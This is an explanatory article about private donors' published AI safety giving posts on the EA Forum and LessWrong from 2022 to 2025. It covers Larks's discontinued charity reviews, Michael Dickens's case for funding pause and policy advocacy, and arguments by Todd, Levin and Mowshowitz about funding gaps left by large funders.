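# Individual donors' published AI safety giving posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, 2022–2025

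## Why individual donors began writing their own AI safety giving guides

In AI safety giving posts, private donors publicly explain how much money they gave, who got it, and why. "AI safety" covers work meant to keep advanced AI from doing great harm, and these donors care most about existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential. The posts mostly appear on two discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. LessWrong belongs to the overlapping rationality community, whose members were arguing about the dangers of AI long before the subject was widely taken seriously. Some of the best-known posts are closer to buyer's guides, in which the writer reviews dozens of charities, says which look good, and may never mention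 a personal gift.

The format is loose. In the EA Forum thread *Where are you donating this year, and why?* (2023), the organisers asked for anything from one sentence to several pages, and told people they needn't state the amount. Marcus Abramovitch (2023), in *My Donations 2023*, wrote that keeping a record helps him improve and shows other people how he decides. Readers argue in the comments, and sometimes people change their financial plans as a result. Michael Dickens (2024), in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, published his reasoning while he still had $35,000 of a planned $40,000 left to give, so that commenters had "a chance to convince me to change my mind". A month later Benjamin Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, made a case for giving soon. Richard Ngo commented that the post had convinced him to sell $200,000 more of his OpenAI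 shares than he otherwise would have.

### Larks's annual reviews

Every December from 2016 to 2021, a pseudonymous writer, Larks, posted a very long review of the organisations working on AI safety, beginning with *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. These reviews were the one obvious place for donors to look if they were unsure where to give. Larks compared the work to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities for donors, and to that of a securities analyst assessing possible investments.

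Larks's method was simple but took a lot of work. Larks read the papers each organisation had produced in the past twelve months, judged how good they were, and compared that with the organisation's budget to get a rough sense of its average cost-effectiveness. To gauge how urgently each organisation needed money, Larks divided its cash and pledged grants by its planned spending for the next year. In 2021 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, had about $2.4 million in hand and planned to spend about $2 million, so it could run for 1.2 years. AI Safety Support, which coached people entering the field, had $440,000 and planned to spend $650,000, so it could run for 0.7 years. Larks was not persuaded by charities that wanted reserves to cover much more than 18 months.

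The second calculation matters more than it looks, because donors are deciding where to make a marginal donation. The value of the next dollar an organisation receives depends on what it adds to the money already there. An organisation can have achieved a lot per dollar spent and still have no good use for another one. Average cost-effectiveness doesn't show whether this is the case, and the size of its reserves gives only a rough indication.

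Larks concentrated on technical research, partly because papers are easy to count and read, and partly out of a belief that progress would come from persuading AI researchers through good technical work. Larks thought that pushing for policy directly could make those researchers hostile, and that policy outreach to the general public was "probably negative in expectation". A donor who wanted to fund campaigning would therefore have found little help in the series even while it lasted. The series also disadvantaged young organisations, since they had no output to judge. Larks accepted this, reasoning that new groups should raise money from people who know them well.

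In the last edition, Larks also asked each organisation which other one it would most like to see funded. The clear winner was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations and makes grants, many of them to individual researchers. Some respondents might have hoped for a grant from the fund, though Larks doubted that this explained much. Larks wrote the section on where to donate in rot13, a simple letter-swapping cipher, so that readers could make up their minds first. Larks gave to the LTFF, with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as probable second choice, but warned readers not to treat this as a recommendation. By then Larks had so many conflicts of interest, some of them confidential, that readers were to assume one for every organisation in the review.

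### The large funders, and some vocabulary

Small donors in this field give alongside a few very large ones. The largest is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, which advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Todd estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving describes its share as concentrated and tells other philanthropists that they "can correct our blind spots and make new bets".

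The next funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF invites a handful of "recommenders" to assess applicants and propose grants. It planned to give $5 million to $15 million in its 2024 round but allocated over $19 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* reports that his donations funded $44 million of grants that year. The LTFF is far smaller, but anyone can give to it. More recent money comes from AI companies' wealth. Austin Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI labs as funders alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz.

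Big funders create a problem that the writers call funging (from "fungible"), in which one donor's gift leads another donor to give less to the same organisation. Suppose a group needs $1 million and Open Philanthropy intends to cover whatever is missing. If a private donor gives $10,000, Open Philanthropy gives $990,000, and the group has the same budget it would have had anyway. In effect, the private donor has given $10,000 to Open Philanthropy's other grantees. This isn't always bad. Dickens was willing to fund one small project that might otherwise have received more from SFF, because he generally likes what SFF does with its money.

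Room for more funding is how much extra money an organisation could use well. Dickens saw no need to give to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group with a $400 million endowment. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, had room for more funding because it wanted $1.6 million for 2025 and was well short of that.

US tax law further complicates giving. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, such as a research charity, are tax-deductible, but the law limits how much the organisation may lobby. A 501(c)(4), such as the Center for AI Policy, may lobby freely, but donors cannot deduct their gifts to it.

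### Why the series stopped

Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* on 30 August that there would be no seventh review. Larks explained that the reviews took a great deal of time, that Larks was busy, and that conflicts of interest had accumulated. Larks also no longer needed to write the reviews to stay involved in the community.

The remaining reason is a challenge from Larks, who asked what small donors could do now that large donors dominated the field. If they gave to a big organisation that Open Philanthropy or FTX already supported, their donation would almost entirely displace money from those funders, so the choice hardly mattered. If they gave to a big organisation those funders had turned down, there was "a high chance you are wrong". If they found a small organisation the funders had never heard of, Larks probably hadn't heard of it either and couldn't help. Much of the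 later writing reads like a reply to this argument.

This is a pretty good argument against writing the guide, but a weaker one against small donors choosing for themselves. It depends on the assumption that large funders turn groups down mainly because the groups aren't good enough, which Todd later disputed, and it doesn't change the case for a donor who does know of an obscure group. One commenter on Larks's notice suggested that the review might now do the most good if the large funders read it and changed their minds.

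Larks later said in a comment that work on the reviews had become "somewhat painful" and that it had never been clear how many people they helped. Some donors did report using them, occasionally years afterwards, but mostly without saying how much money was involved. Under the LessWrong copy of the notice, in *Larks's Shortform*, one reader had never cared about where to donate but would miss the reviews as a way of catching up on research. Many people treated the reviews as a bibliography, and the section on Larks's own donation may have been the least read part. Another reader there said he had informally committed to taking over, and Larks advised him to aim for mid-December, in time for the American giving season.

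### What donors had instead

The possible guides that Dickens went through two years later included no successor. People kept surveying the field, though. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, from 2022, described each team's problem, its approach and roughly how many people worked on it, and listed Larks's among earlier overviews. A much longer index of technical research agendas followed in 2023. Its compilers contrasted it with "the late Larks reviews", said that directing donations wasn't their main aim, and suggested that willing donors use specialist funds. They also left out governance and advocacy, though they said it was obviously the year for both.

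Dickens ran into that omission in 2024. He wanted to fund AI policy work but didn't feel qualified to judge it, so he looked for an expert grantmaker to do that for him. The LTFF had given very little to policy, and its AI-focused spinoff had made no grants yet. SFF had made some policy grants but mostly funded other things. Manifund is a fundraising site that gives selected people ("regrantors") a budget to hand out. Three of the six regrantors in its AI programme were current or former employees of AI companies, which made him reluctant to trust their judgment. Only Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had current recommendations on AI policy. He discovered these late, after much research of his own, and three of its seven picks were his three least favourite organisations. He ended up evaluating the organisations himself.

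This shows a gap for one donor with strong views. Some advice was available, and a donor content with technical research could have given to the LTFF in ten minutes. But donors couldn't easily find an independent, up-to-date comparison of policy groups by someone who shared Dickens's doubts about the big funders.

### The quiet years and the posts of 2024 and 2025

Few detailed posts about personal AI safety giving date from 2022 and 2023. The EA Forum's *Giving Season (2023)* included a Donation Election, and people wrote about their donations at length, but often about other causes. *Extended Navel-Gazing On My 2023 Donations*, for instance, works out whether spending 7,300 Canadian dollars on 486 tourniquets would save a life. Abramovitch, who runs a crypto trading fund, gave away $29,003.98 in 2023 on an official income of $45,000, and none of it went to an AI safety group. He was already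 directing money to such groups as a Manifund regrantor, and he thought animal welfare was more neglected. Some donors mentioned AI safety giving in shorter comments. One reported shifting towards existential risk that year because AI seemed to be arriving faster, and gave 16,000 to AI safety and the long-term future, 9,000 to animals and 4,000 to global health.

The shortage of AI safety giving posts probably had more to do with donors thinking their money wasn't needed than with the collapse of FTX, though this is a guess. The cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, along with its foundation, which had recently become one of the field's big funders. But Larks had stopped writing more than two months earlier, and had named FTX's funding as one of the reasons small donors were no longer needed. The donors who wrote in 2023 don't attribute the shortage to the collapse either. A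 year after it, Abramovitch told a commenter that x-risk still had "more than we currently know what to do with".

In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) recalled that he hadn't seen many great opportunities as an SFF recommender in 2021. When he served again in 2024, there were more than twice as many applications, they were better, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. Todd was also a recommender in SFF's 2024 round, so their two guides draw on much the same applications, and their agreement on an organisation shouldn't count as two independent discoveries. The next year, Dickens (2025) published *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, and Ngo (2025) published *My 2025 donations (so far)*, which began as a short LessWrong post.

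| Date | Writer | Occupation or background | Main conclusion, and sum where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Larks | Pseudonymous; institutional investment | Ends the annual reviews; large donors leave little for a small donor's guide to do |
| 2023 | Abramovitch | Runs a crypto trading fund | Animal welfare is more neglected than x-risk; $29,003.98, none to AI safety groups |
| November 2024 | Dickens | Studied computer science | Policy advocacy beats technical research; $40,000 given or planned |
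| Late 2024 | Mowshowitz | Full-time blogger; runs Balsa Research, a policy nonprofit | Give where you have local knowledge; a guide to charities, without a personal total |
| December 2024 | Todd | Co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity | Fund what Good Ventures won't or can't; a guide, without a personal total |
| December 2024 | Ngo, commenting on Todd | Holder of OpenAI shares | Sells $200,000 more in shares in order to donate |
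| 2025 | Ngo, *My 2025 donations (so far)* | As above | Explains his own gifts; doesn't encourage donating by people with less than a few million dollars in assets |
| November 2025 | Dickens | As above | Keeps his focus on AI policy and reviews organisations again |

Mowshowitz published another edition of his guide in 2025, but there is none for 2026. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave a shorter update on his top picks and said he hadn't had time to update the full post. Larks had said much the same four years earlier.

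## Michael Dickens's case for policy advocacy and pause groups

Michael Dickens worried about existential risk for about a decade before he donated to reduce it. He held back because he didn't like the cause. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he explained that present-day animal suffering is so vast that working on anything else felt irresponsible, and that people who talk about human extinction often seem to forget every other species. So he gave to animal groups with the distant future in mind, and to global priorities research, the academic study of which problems matter most. He described funding this research as paying other people to think about the question so that he didn't have to.

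Dickens says his beliefs mostly didn't change in 2024, but he stopped letting distaste override them. He gave a credence (his confidence that a claim is true, as a percentage) for nearly every step of his argument, which makes it easy to see where the argument is weak.

### From animals to AI policy

Dickens is still 90% confident that animal welfare today matters far more in total than human welfare, and 90% confident that it is more neglected than x-risk. But he expects animals to do fairly well if people build a friendly AI. He is therefore 75% confident that an extra dollar would do more good against x-risk than for animals if the two causes had equal funding. His confidence drops to 65% at actual funding levels, where x-risk gets much more. He is 70% confident in favoring x-risk over global priorities research, because he thinks researchers have almost no chance of settling the deep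 questions of ethics before human-level AI arrives, however much money they get.

Dickens discusses the other existential risks only briefly. He is 95% confident that engineered pandemics are less likely than AI to cause extinction, 85% confident of the same for nuclear war, and 90% confident that climate change isn't a serious existential threat.

Next he compares policy with alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He doesn't see how researchers will finish in time. Advanced AI may be much harder to build than it looks, or alignment may be easy, but a donation can't make either more likely. He used to be even more pessimistic about policy. Then California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and only the governor's veto stopped it. Polls also suggested that the public would listen to talk of extinction,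 which people with better social skills than his had told him to avoid. He is now 80% confident that policy is the more promising approach, and he trusts his own judgment of policy groups more than he used to.

Dickens's pessimism about research is hard to weigh. He says he has no expertise in AI, took three university courses on it with below-average grades, and knows that experts disagree about how close a solution is. A donor who trusts the more hopeful researchers could accept his argument up to this point and still fund research.

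The choice of policy advocacy over policy research is the weakest step in the argument, and Dickens more or less admits this, writing "I don't really know about this one." He is 70% confident that the gap between no regulation and mediocre regulation is bigger than the gap between mediocre and good regulation, and 90% confident that advocacy is more neglected than research. He is only 50% confident that a law to slow AI is easy to write, and in a footnote he mocks that claim as the sort of thing people say about subjects they don't understand.

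He returned to the question in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, a September 2025 report for the think tank Rethink Priorities. He cited an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. He also argued that research pays off slowly, while advanced AI might be only a few years away. This is a better argument than his 2024 one, though he wrote the report in three months and has no background in policy.

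### Why a pause

Dickens wants governments to slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems, and he is 85% confident that this is better than advancing AI and safety research side by side. He thinks the best opposing argument is that if careful companies stop, China or a reckless company will build these systems first. He is 90% sure this argument is wrong, because he believes that China was behind and seemed less interested in racing, that treaties had worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons, and that an AI nobody can align would kill everyone, whoever builds it.

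Dickens also responds to the objection that delaying AI wastes its benefits. He argues that getting AI sooner helps only the people alive now, while extinction would eliminate all future generations. He also addresses the worry that the expansion of the universe is carrying resources out of reach. He calculates that if the reachable region stays usable for another billion years, waiting a century would lose about 0.00003% of it, a smaller loss than even a 0.001% chance of extinction.

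He gave each of five such rebuttals roughly an 80% chance of being right. If they were independent, the chance of all five being right would be about a third, but he doesn't think they are. If he were wrong about wasted benefits, he would switch sides, while being wrong about some of the others would only make a pause less attractive.

He reasons similarly about the quality of regulation. He would rather have blunt rules now than wait for carefully written ones if waiting raises the chance of extinction by even one percentage point, because he thinks stifling the economy isn't 1% as bad as everyone dying. He also favoured working against AI companies over working with them (80% confidence), although a comment by the blogger Scott Alexander on the good that insiders have done made him less certain.

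### The model

Dickens compares a donation to alignment research to a vote, which matters only if it breaks a tie. The donation makes a difference only if total spending lands almost exactly on the unknown cost of solving alignment. His median guesses are that solving alignment will cost $100 billion and that the world will spend $1 billion. If both guesses were right, another $40,000 would achieve nothing.

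But the guesses are very uncertain, so the important number is the probability that the true cost is near $1 billion. Dickens uses a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, so a cost ten or a hundred times higher or lower than the middle guess wouldn't be surprising. By default, his model gives a 25% chance that the cost is below $1 billion and a 25% chance that it is above $1 trillion.

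With these inputs, he found that a donation to policy was about three times as cost-effective as one to research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. Research is more cost-effective if there is close to a 50% chance of solving alignment without government intervention.

A simplified calculation, which isn't Dickens's own, gives a rough estimate of what extra research funding achieves. If spending is exactly $1 billion and the cost of solving alignment has his default quartiles, there is a 25% chance that this is already enough money. The standard deviation of the log of the cost is ln(1,000) ÷ (2 × 0.6745), or 5.12. The probability density at $1 billion is 0.318 ÷ 5.12, or about 0.062 per billion dollars, so an extra $1 million raises the chance of solving alignment by about 6 in 100,000, or 1 in 16,000. That is very good value for $1 million. Even on these pessimistic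 assumptions, research isn't a waste of money, so the case for policy depends on policy being an even better use of it.

Dickens reports in a footnote that if he narrows the quartiles to $10 billion and $1 trillion, the value of giving to research drops to about zero. The simplified version doesn't reproduce this. The chance that $1 billion is enough falls to 9%, but an extra $1 million still raises that chance by about 5 in 100,000. Either his model includes something that the simplified version leaves out, or the footnote is wrong. A smaller mismatch is that his default quartiles imply a median cost of about $32 billion, while the text gives $100 billion, which is the median of the narrower quartiles.

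This makes little difference, because Dickens chose policy first and built the model afterwards. He says that if the model's results had conflicted with his beliefs, he would have changed the model, and that he would have changed his beliefs only if he couldn't find a reasonable way to make it fit. He also calls the numbers made up. The model is useful for showing how the answer depends on the assumptions, but it isn't independent evidence for policy.

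### Twenty-eight organisations

Dickens then listed every group he could find that worked on AI policy and reviewed 28 of them. He spent one to two hours on each, relied almost entirely on public documents, and stopped as soon as he found a reason not to donate.

Dickens mainly checked whether a group made concrete proposals and whether those proposals related to extinction. The Center for AI Policy, which has since largely shut down, did well. Its model bill would have made buyers of advanced $30,000 chips fill in a one-page form, required permits for the most advanced AI systems, and given the government emergency powers to shut down an AI that was going rogue. Dickens rated the Center for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, poorly because it had urged the British government to make sure regulators had enough expertise, a goal he noted nobody opposes.

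Some readers replied that groups like this do their best work in private. Dickens answered that he has no reason to trust a group's private work if its public work is poor. That is a fair rule for a donor who can't see the private work, but it favours groups whose job is to attract public attention.

His shortlist rests on four criteria. The organisation should:

- try to persuade policy-makers;
- put extinction risk ahead of other AI problems;
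- focus on the United States;
- need the money.

Only three groups met all four, and they took the middle places in his top five.

1. **AI Safety and Governance Fund.** This tiny organisation planned to buy advertisements to test which explanations of AI risk persuade people. The results could improve everyone else's campaigns, and the project was cheap. Dickens expected it to fall down the list quickly once it had some money.
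2. **PauseAI US.** It organises protests and lobbies Congress. Dickens thought that at equal funding, persuading policy-makers would probably beat persuading the public (60%), but protests had so little money that he preferred them at the margin.
3. **Center for AI Policy.** Its staff had more political experience than Palisade's, and he expected its blunter message to put off institutional funders.
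4. **Palisade Research.** It demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policy-makers. Dickens has friends there and tried to correct for that. He also had a rule of thumb against funding anything that Open Philanthropy funds, and one of its grantmakers then commented that it had just recommended a grant to Palisade.
5. **Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).** This was one of the first groups to take AI risk seriously, and it had recently switched its focus from technical research to campaigning for a shutdown of frontier AI development. Dickens rated its leaders highly but thought it was aiming at the general public.

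Dickens's gifts don't follow the ranking exactly. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US and $5,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund, keeping the second gift small because he didn't want to supply too much of the fund's budget. He had already given $5,000 to PauseAI Global, which supports volunteers outside the US, when he thought the two PauseAI groups were still one organisation. Otherwise, he would have given that money to PauseAI US.

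In a November appeal, PauseAI US (2024) said it had received nothing in SFF's main round and had funding only until the end of the year. One commenter estimated that Dickens's $30,000 would bring it to five-sixths of its target. The public record confirms only part of the plan. Manifund lists Dickens as giving about $5,000 each to the fund, PauseAI Global and PauseAI US, but he may have sent the rest another way. A year later, he said he had given the fund $10,000 in total.

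### The argument about checking drafts

Dickens didn't show the organisations his reviews before publishing *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. Less than an hour and a half after it was posted, Malo Bourgon of MIRI pointed out a mistake in the comments, saying that MIRI does work with policy-makers. It had a small technical governance team, and Bourgon had just spent a week in Washington, his third such trip that year. Dickens added a correction and raised his opinion of MIRI, but left it in fifth place.

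A commenter, Abby Babby, argued that anyone writing a report that so many people take seriously has some responsibility to let the groups check the facts first. Dickens had thought about this and disagreed, because contacting 28 organisations might have delayed the post until the next year, after his 2024 donations were due. He also worried that talking to people would make him too polite to state harsh truths, and he said the groups could reply in public. Abby Babby answered that some of them can't discuss sensitive political work in public, and that people who read the first version rarely come back for the corrected one.

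Another commenter, Jason, argued in Dickens's defence that organisations have already decided what to tell small donors, so asking them would reveal little. Larks, who had years of practice at asking them, thought this was plainly false, because Bourgon would almost certainly have caught the error. Larks added that small groups leave out many facts they would happily put in an email. Larks used to send each group its own section using a template, track the replies in a spreadsheet, and allow a few days for comments. Larks accepted the point about politeness.

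Larks has the stronger case here, at least on accuracy. A second error turned up the next day, when a reader questioned the claim that the Centre for the Governance of AI does more alignment research than policy research. Dickens looked again and thought he had probably been wrong, but went no further because it wouldn't affect his own donations. That was less helpful to readers who were using his list to find policy research to fund.

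### Do protests work?

In 2024 Dickens had backed protests on what he later called "vague arguments". *Do Protests Work* (Dickens, 2025), published the following April, reviews the best evidence he could find. It leaves out studies that show only a correlation between protests and public support, since the support may have caused the protests. The five remaining studies are natural experiments, which mostly rely on rain. Bad weather keeps protesters at home, and unexpected rain is unrelated to a county's politics. If places that stayed dry on the day of the protests later moved further towards the protesters' side, the protests probably caused the difference.

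| Protest | Effect linked to the protests | How Dickens treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share up 1.55 percentage points | Included |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates up 2.48 points | Included, though rain alone didn't predict attendance, so the researchers combined several weather measures |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Favourable views of environmental protection up 0.9 points in later surveys | Included |
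| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | Left out of the main results after failed placebo tests |
| Violent civil rights protests, 1960s | Democratic share of the white vote down 5.56 points | Analysed separately from peaceful protests |

A placebo test checks whether rain on some other date predicts the same result, which it shouldn't. The Tea Party researchers tried 627 other dates, and hardly any showed an effect as large as the protest day's. For Black Lives Matter, six of nine placebo periods gave statistically significant results, so the weather results probably reflected something besides the protests.

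Dickens pooled results from the three peaceful protests whose evidence he trusted and found an average gain of 1.59 points, with a standard error of 0.48. To account for disappointing results that researchers might not have published, he added an imaginary study for each real one, with the same precision but no effect. This halved the gain to 0.8 points and left it barely significant. He ended up 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts. He disclosed that he had given to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work.

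This is careful work, and better evidence than most donors have for what they fund, but it is unclear how far it applies to PauseAI US. Every protest in *Do Protests Work* was large, nationwide and American, and Dickens acknowledges that small protests or more radical demands might have different results. The studies also mostly measured votes, and people who want to pause AI have no obvious party to vote for, whereas Tea Party supporters could vote Republican. There is less evidence on how protests affect politicians' behavior, though the Tea Party study did link the protests to more conservative voting in Congress.

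### What changed in 2025

In his report for Rethink Priorities, Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and identified 77 organisations. He was supposed to survey the whole field, but he narrowed the scope to advocacy about extinction risk and to making advanced AI go well for animals. His four favourite projects were talking to policy-makers about existential risk, drafting legislation, persuading AI companies to train models to be kinder to animals, and planning for animal welfare after advanced AI arrives.

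Dickens at first refused to cover animals, but a rough calculation changed his mind. If there's an 80% chance that an AI aligned with humans is also good for animals, there's a 20% chance of a bad outcome, yet this problem gets far less than 20% as much funding as AI safety. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to existing funding, the animal work is more cost-effective. This assumes that money is about equally able to fix both problems, which nobody knows. He still didn't donate to the animal work, because the advocacy he likes best is also badly underfunded and a pause would allow more time to address the risk to animals too.

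By November, in his post on where he was donating that year, Dickens had become more confident in a pause and more pessimistic overall. He titled one section "There is no good plan". He didn't expect a pause to happen, moderate regulation to be enough, or alignment researchers to succeed. He put the chance of doom at around 50% and thought that if humanity survived, it would be through luck. He called advocating a global ban on unsafe AI "a bad plan" but considered it less bad than the others, and admitted that he had no strong argument for this. His case for a pause therefore depended heavily on the alternatives being hopeless, and he was never in a good position to judge the technical ones.

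Dickens came to rate MIRI more highly, partly because of what he calls a "stable preference bonus". It had been his second choice in 2015 and a finalist in 2024, so he expected to keep liking it. This adjustment is sensible for a donor who often changes his mind, though a preference can also last ten years because it hasn't been tested.

Dickens again gave, or at least planned to give, his $40,000 to PauseAI US. As he had expected, the protests had produced no big visible effects, and he counted this as weak evidence against them. He thinks most of their value comes from the small chance that they suddenly grow, perhaps after an AI accident frightens people. He had also come to appreciate the group's letter-writing campaigns. In May the group had asked supporters to write to Congress against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. He believed nobody else was running such campaigns,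 and thought they might be the most important thing PauseAI US does.

In principle, Dickens still prefers political advocacy to protests. He chose PauseAI US because it was small, had no support from grantmakers, and did work that would otherwise go undone. He also found its lobbying easier to trust because the group talks openly about extinction. But its lobbyist was less experienced than some at other groups, and in his September report Dickens cites a book that found hiring former policy-makers to be one of the best predictors of lobbying success.

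Dickens thought he might also give to a political group before the end of the year, and promised a follow-up if he did. A reader commented that his posts had inspired much of their giving. The reader had donated almost $30,000 over the past year, 70% of it to AI policy organisations, and most of that to Palisade.

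## The case for funding what large donors miss

Marcus Abramovitch, who gave nothing to AI safety groups in 2023, told a commenter that few x-risk organisations were really short of money, and that several could spend much less and get about the same results. A donor who agrees would do better to give elsewhere, even if they are very worried about AI. Abramovitch gave $8,003.98 to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, $5,000 each to Rethink Priorities, Animal Ethics, the Insect Institute and the Shrimp Welfare Project, and the remaining $1,000 to the Wild Animal Initiative.

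His shrimp donation is an example of the undervalued opportunities he was looking for. He thinks there is a 30–40% chance that shrimp are sentient, yet the world farms about 440 billion of them a year as if the chance were zero. He compared this to a prediction market that prices a plausible outcome at zero. Other donors looked for similar opportunities within AI safety.

They had some reason to expect one. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a 2023 overview, the LTFF reported a funding gap of roughly $450,000 a month over the next six months. Open Philanthropy's AI safety teams had enough money but too little capacity to give it out. So Abramovitch could be right that the field had plenty of money, but good projects could still go unfunded because that money had to pass through a few busy grantmakers.

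### What Good Ventures wouldn't or couldn't fund

Todd's December 2024 post is largely a list of such projects. Good Ventures, the source of over half the field's philanthropic money, had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high-school students, the rationality community, and "post-alignment" questions such as digital sentience. As a foundation, it also couldn't contribute to political campaigns, and it couldn't easily fund many think tanks outside the US because they don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Open Philanthropy had also struggled to hire people to assess technical research, so Todd suspected that it was underfunding groups like FAR AI.

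He guessed that many groups in these categories could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's 2024 round. A funding bar is the amount of good per dollar that a funder must expect from a project to support it. If the bar is twice as high for think tanks outside the US, a donor who funds the best one that missed out does about twice as much good per dollar as a donor who funds the best project that missed out elsewhere.

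This is a direct reply to Larks, who had warned that anyone backing a group the large funders had rejected was probably wrong. Todd argues that the donor only has to be free of Open Philanthropy's restrictions, not a better judge. His reply works less well for one item on his list, organisations that Open Philanthropy had decided were below its bar "for whatever reason". His example is most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Open Philanthropy had considered and rejected that work, so Larks's warning still applies. The estimate of 1.5 to 3 is one recommender's impression of one grant round, and Todd doesn't show how he got it.

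Todd's suggestions included SecureBio, which works on biological risks. SFF had given it $250,000, and he would have been happy to see it get $1 million. Apollo Research, a European group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had also received $250,000, but its budget was in the millions. The Center for AI Safety and its political arm had received $2.7 million between them and could use more. He also named METR, another model tester, whose computing costs were growing fast. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, faced a large shortfall. Non-trivial, which runs programmes for high-school students, needed $1 million. Todd said the list wasn't a blanket recommendation.

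He thought small donors could also act as "angel donors", finding organisations too small or new for Open Philanthropy to notice and passing them on once they had proved themselves. He expected other funders to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which was a reason to give soon.

### Advice from inside Open Philanthropy

The same year, Trevor Levin (2024), in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, disputed what he called the "semi-popular belief" that small gifts merely funge with large ones. Levin worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team but was writing in a personal capacity, and he mentioned that several senior colleagues had argued with him about the subject. He listed four kinds of work that suit small donors:

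- work that would suffer if a major funder paid for all or most of it, for instance because it needs to look independent;
- work that major funders can't find or assess in time, such as one-off events, individual projects and career changes;
- work where the law limits the size of gifts, such as political campaigns;
- areas that major funders have decided not to enter.

A donor can fund this work directly or through a fund such as the LTFF. Giving directly is faster in an emergency, can support campaigns and lobbying groups that some funds can't, and avoids any awkwardness for the recipient about the fund's reputation. It also adds another person's judgment to a field short of grantmakers. Giving through a fund takes minutes, usually has better tax treatment, and lets the donor give on a regular schedule instead of saving up for a good opportunity.

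Levin thought people who work in AI safety should give at least some of their donations to it, because they hear about projects that funders miss and can judge those projects better than most donors can. Many give to global health or animals instead, to hedge against being wrong about AI, to show that their altruism is sincere, or to keep their spirits up. He suggested working out how big a gift those purposes need and giving the rest to AI safety. In a footnote he added that hedging makes more sense for a movement than for one person, since nobody thinks an individual should hold several part-time jobs in different causes. The comparison is a bit unfair, because splitting a donation has almost none of the drawbacks of splitting a career, which wastes years of training.

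One commenter worried about what happens to a community whose members fund the people they work and socialise with. Levin agreed that donors should apply "a pretty strong penalty" to such gifts. He pointed out that an AI safety researcher can also judge a promising project run by strangers thousands of miles away.

His job puts him in a good position to know what large funders leave out, but it may also have limited what he could say. The only organisation he singled out for a donation was Epoch, which researches where AI is heading. He offered to discuss advocacy and campaigns privately with people planning to give about $25,000 or more over the next couple of years. A reader with $1,000 to give learned which categories to consider, but little about the options within them.

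### Giving where you know something

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues, as he had the year before, that the best places to give are those where the donor has local knowledge, such as a researcher whose work they have followed for years. His reason is adverse selection. The obviously excellent charities probably have their money already, so a stranger choosing among well-known groups is often looking at those that better-informed donors passed over. A donor avoids this problem if they know that others haven't given because they've never heard of the project. Larks couldn't write a guide for such a donor, because the opportunities depend on what that donor knows.

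He also tells readers to rely on their own theory of impact, their view of what matters and how to change it. If they think an organisation promotes bad policy, they shouldn't fund it just because he likes it. He follows this rule indirectly when he rates the Foundation for American Innovation highly for its ability to talk to Republicans in their own terms, even though he strongly disagrees with some of what its AI writers say.

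Mowshowitz's warning against thinking only about the margin is more unusual among these writers. If donors always ask what the next dollar will do, a charity gains by leaving its best project unfunded and saying it is in danger. A charity that protects its core work looks as if it needs nothing. Mowshowitz tells donors who insist on being the funder of last resort that they are "defecting", and wants them to reward good past work as well. His argument challenges Todd, who looks for funding gaps, and Dickens, who prefers neglected protest groups. One $5,000 donor has little effect on how charities behave, but the incentive becomes real if most donors follow the same rule.

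The 2025 list has about 80 entries, sorted by type of work. Each organisation gets a confidence rating, where even "low" is meant as high praise, and nearly all get a funding rating. "Low" funding need means that less than about $250,000 would probably cover everything, and "high" means the group could use more than about $2 million. One reader objected that this is misleading, because a tiny group about to close for lack of $50,000 would be rated "Funding Needed: Low" and someone skimming the list would pass it by. The reader is right, and the label works against Mowshowitz's own advice, since small, obscure groups are the ones he most wants donors to find.

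He lists his own nonprofit, Balsa Research, first ("I make the rules here"), followed by his blog. After those, his top pick is Lightcone, his "clear number one". He discloses that he sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, once Lightcone's parent organisation, that his writing appears on LessWrong, and that he has long known everyone involved. Lightcone also fits the argument about gaps left by large donors. In 2024, *The Big Nonprofits Post* reported that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund Lightcone even though Open Philanthropy's own recommenders had found it highly effective. A lawsuit from FTX had also made it very hard for Lightcone to raise money until the two sides settled.

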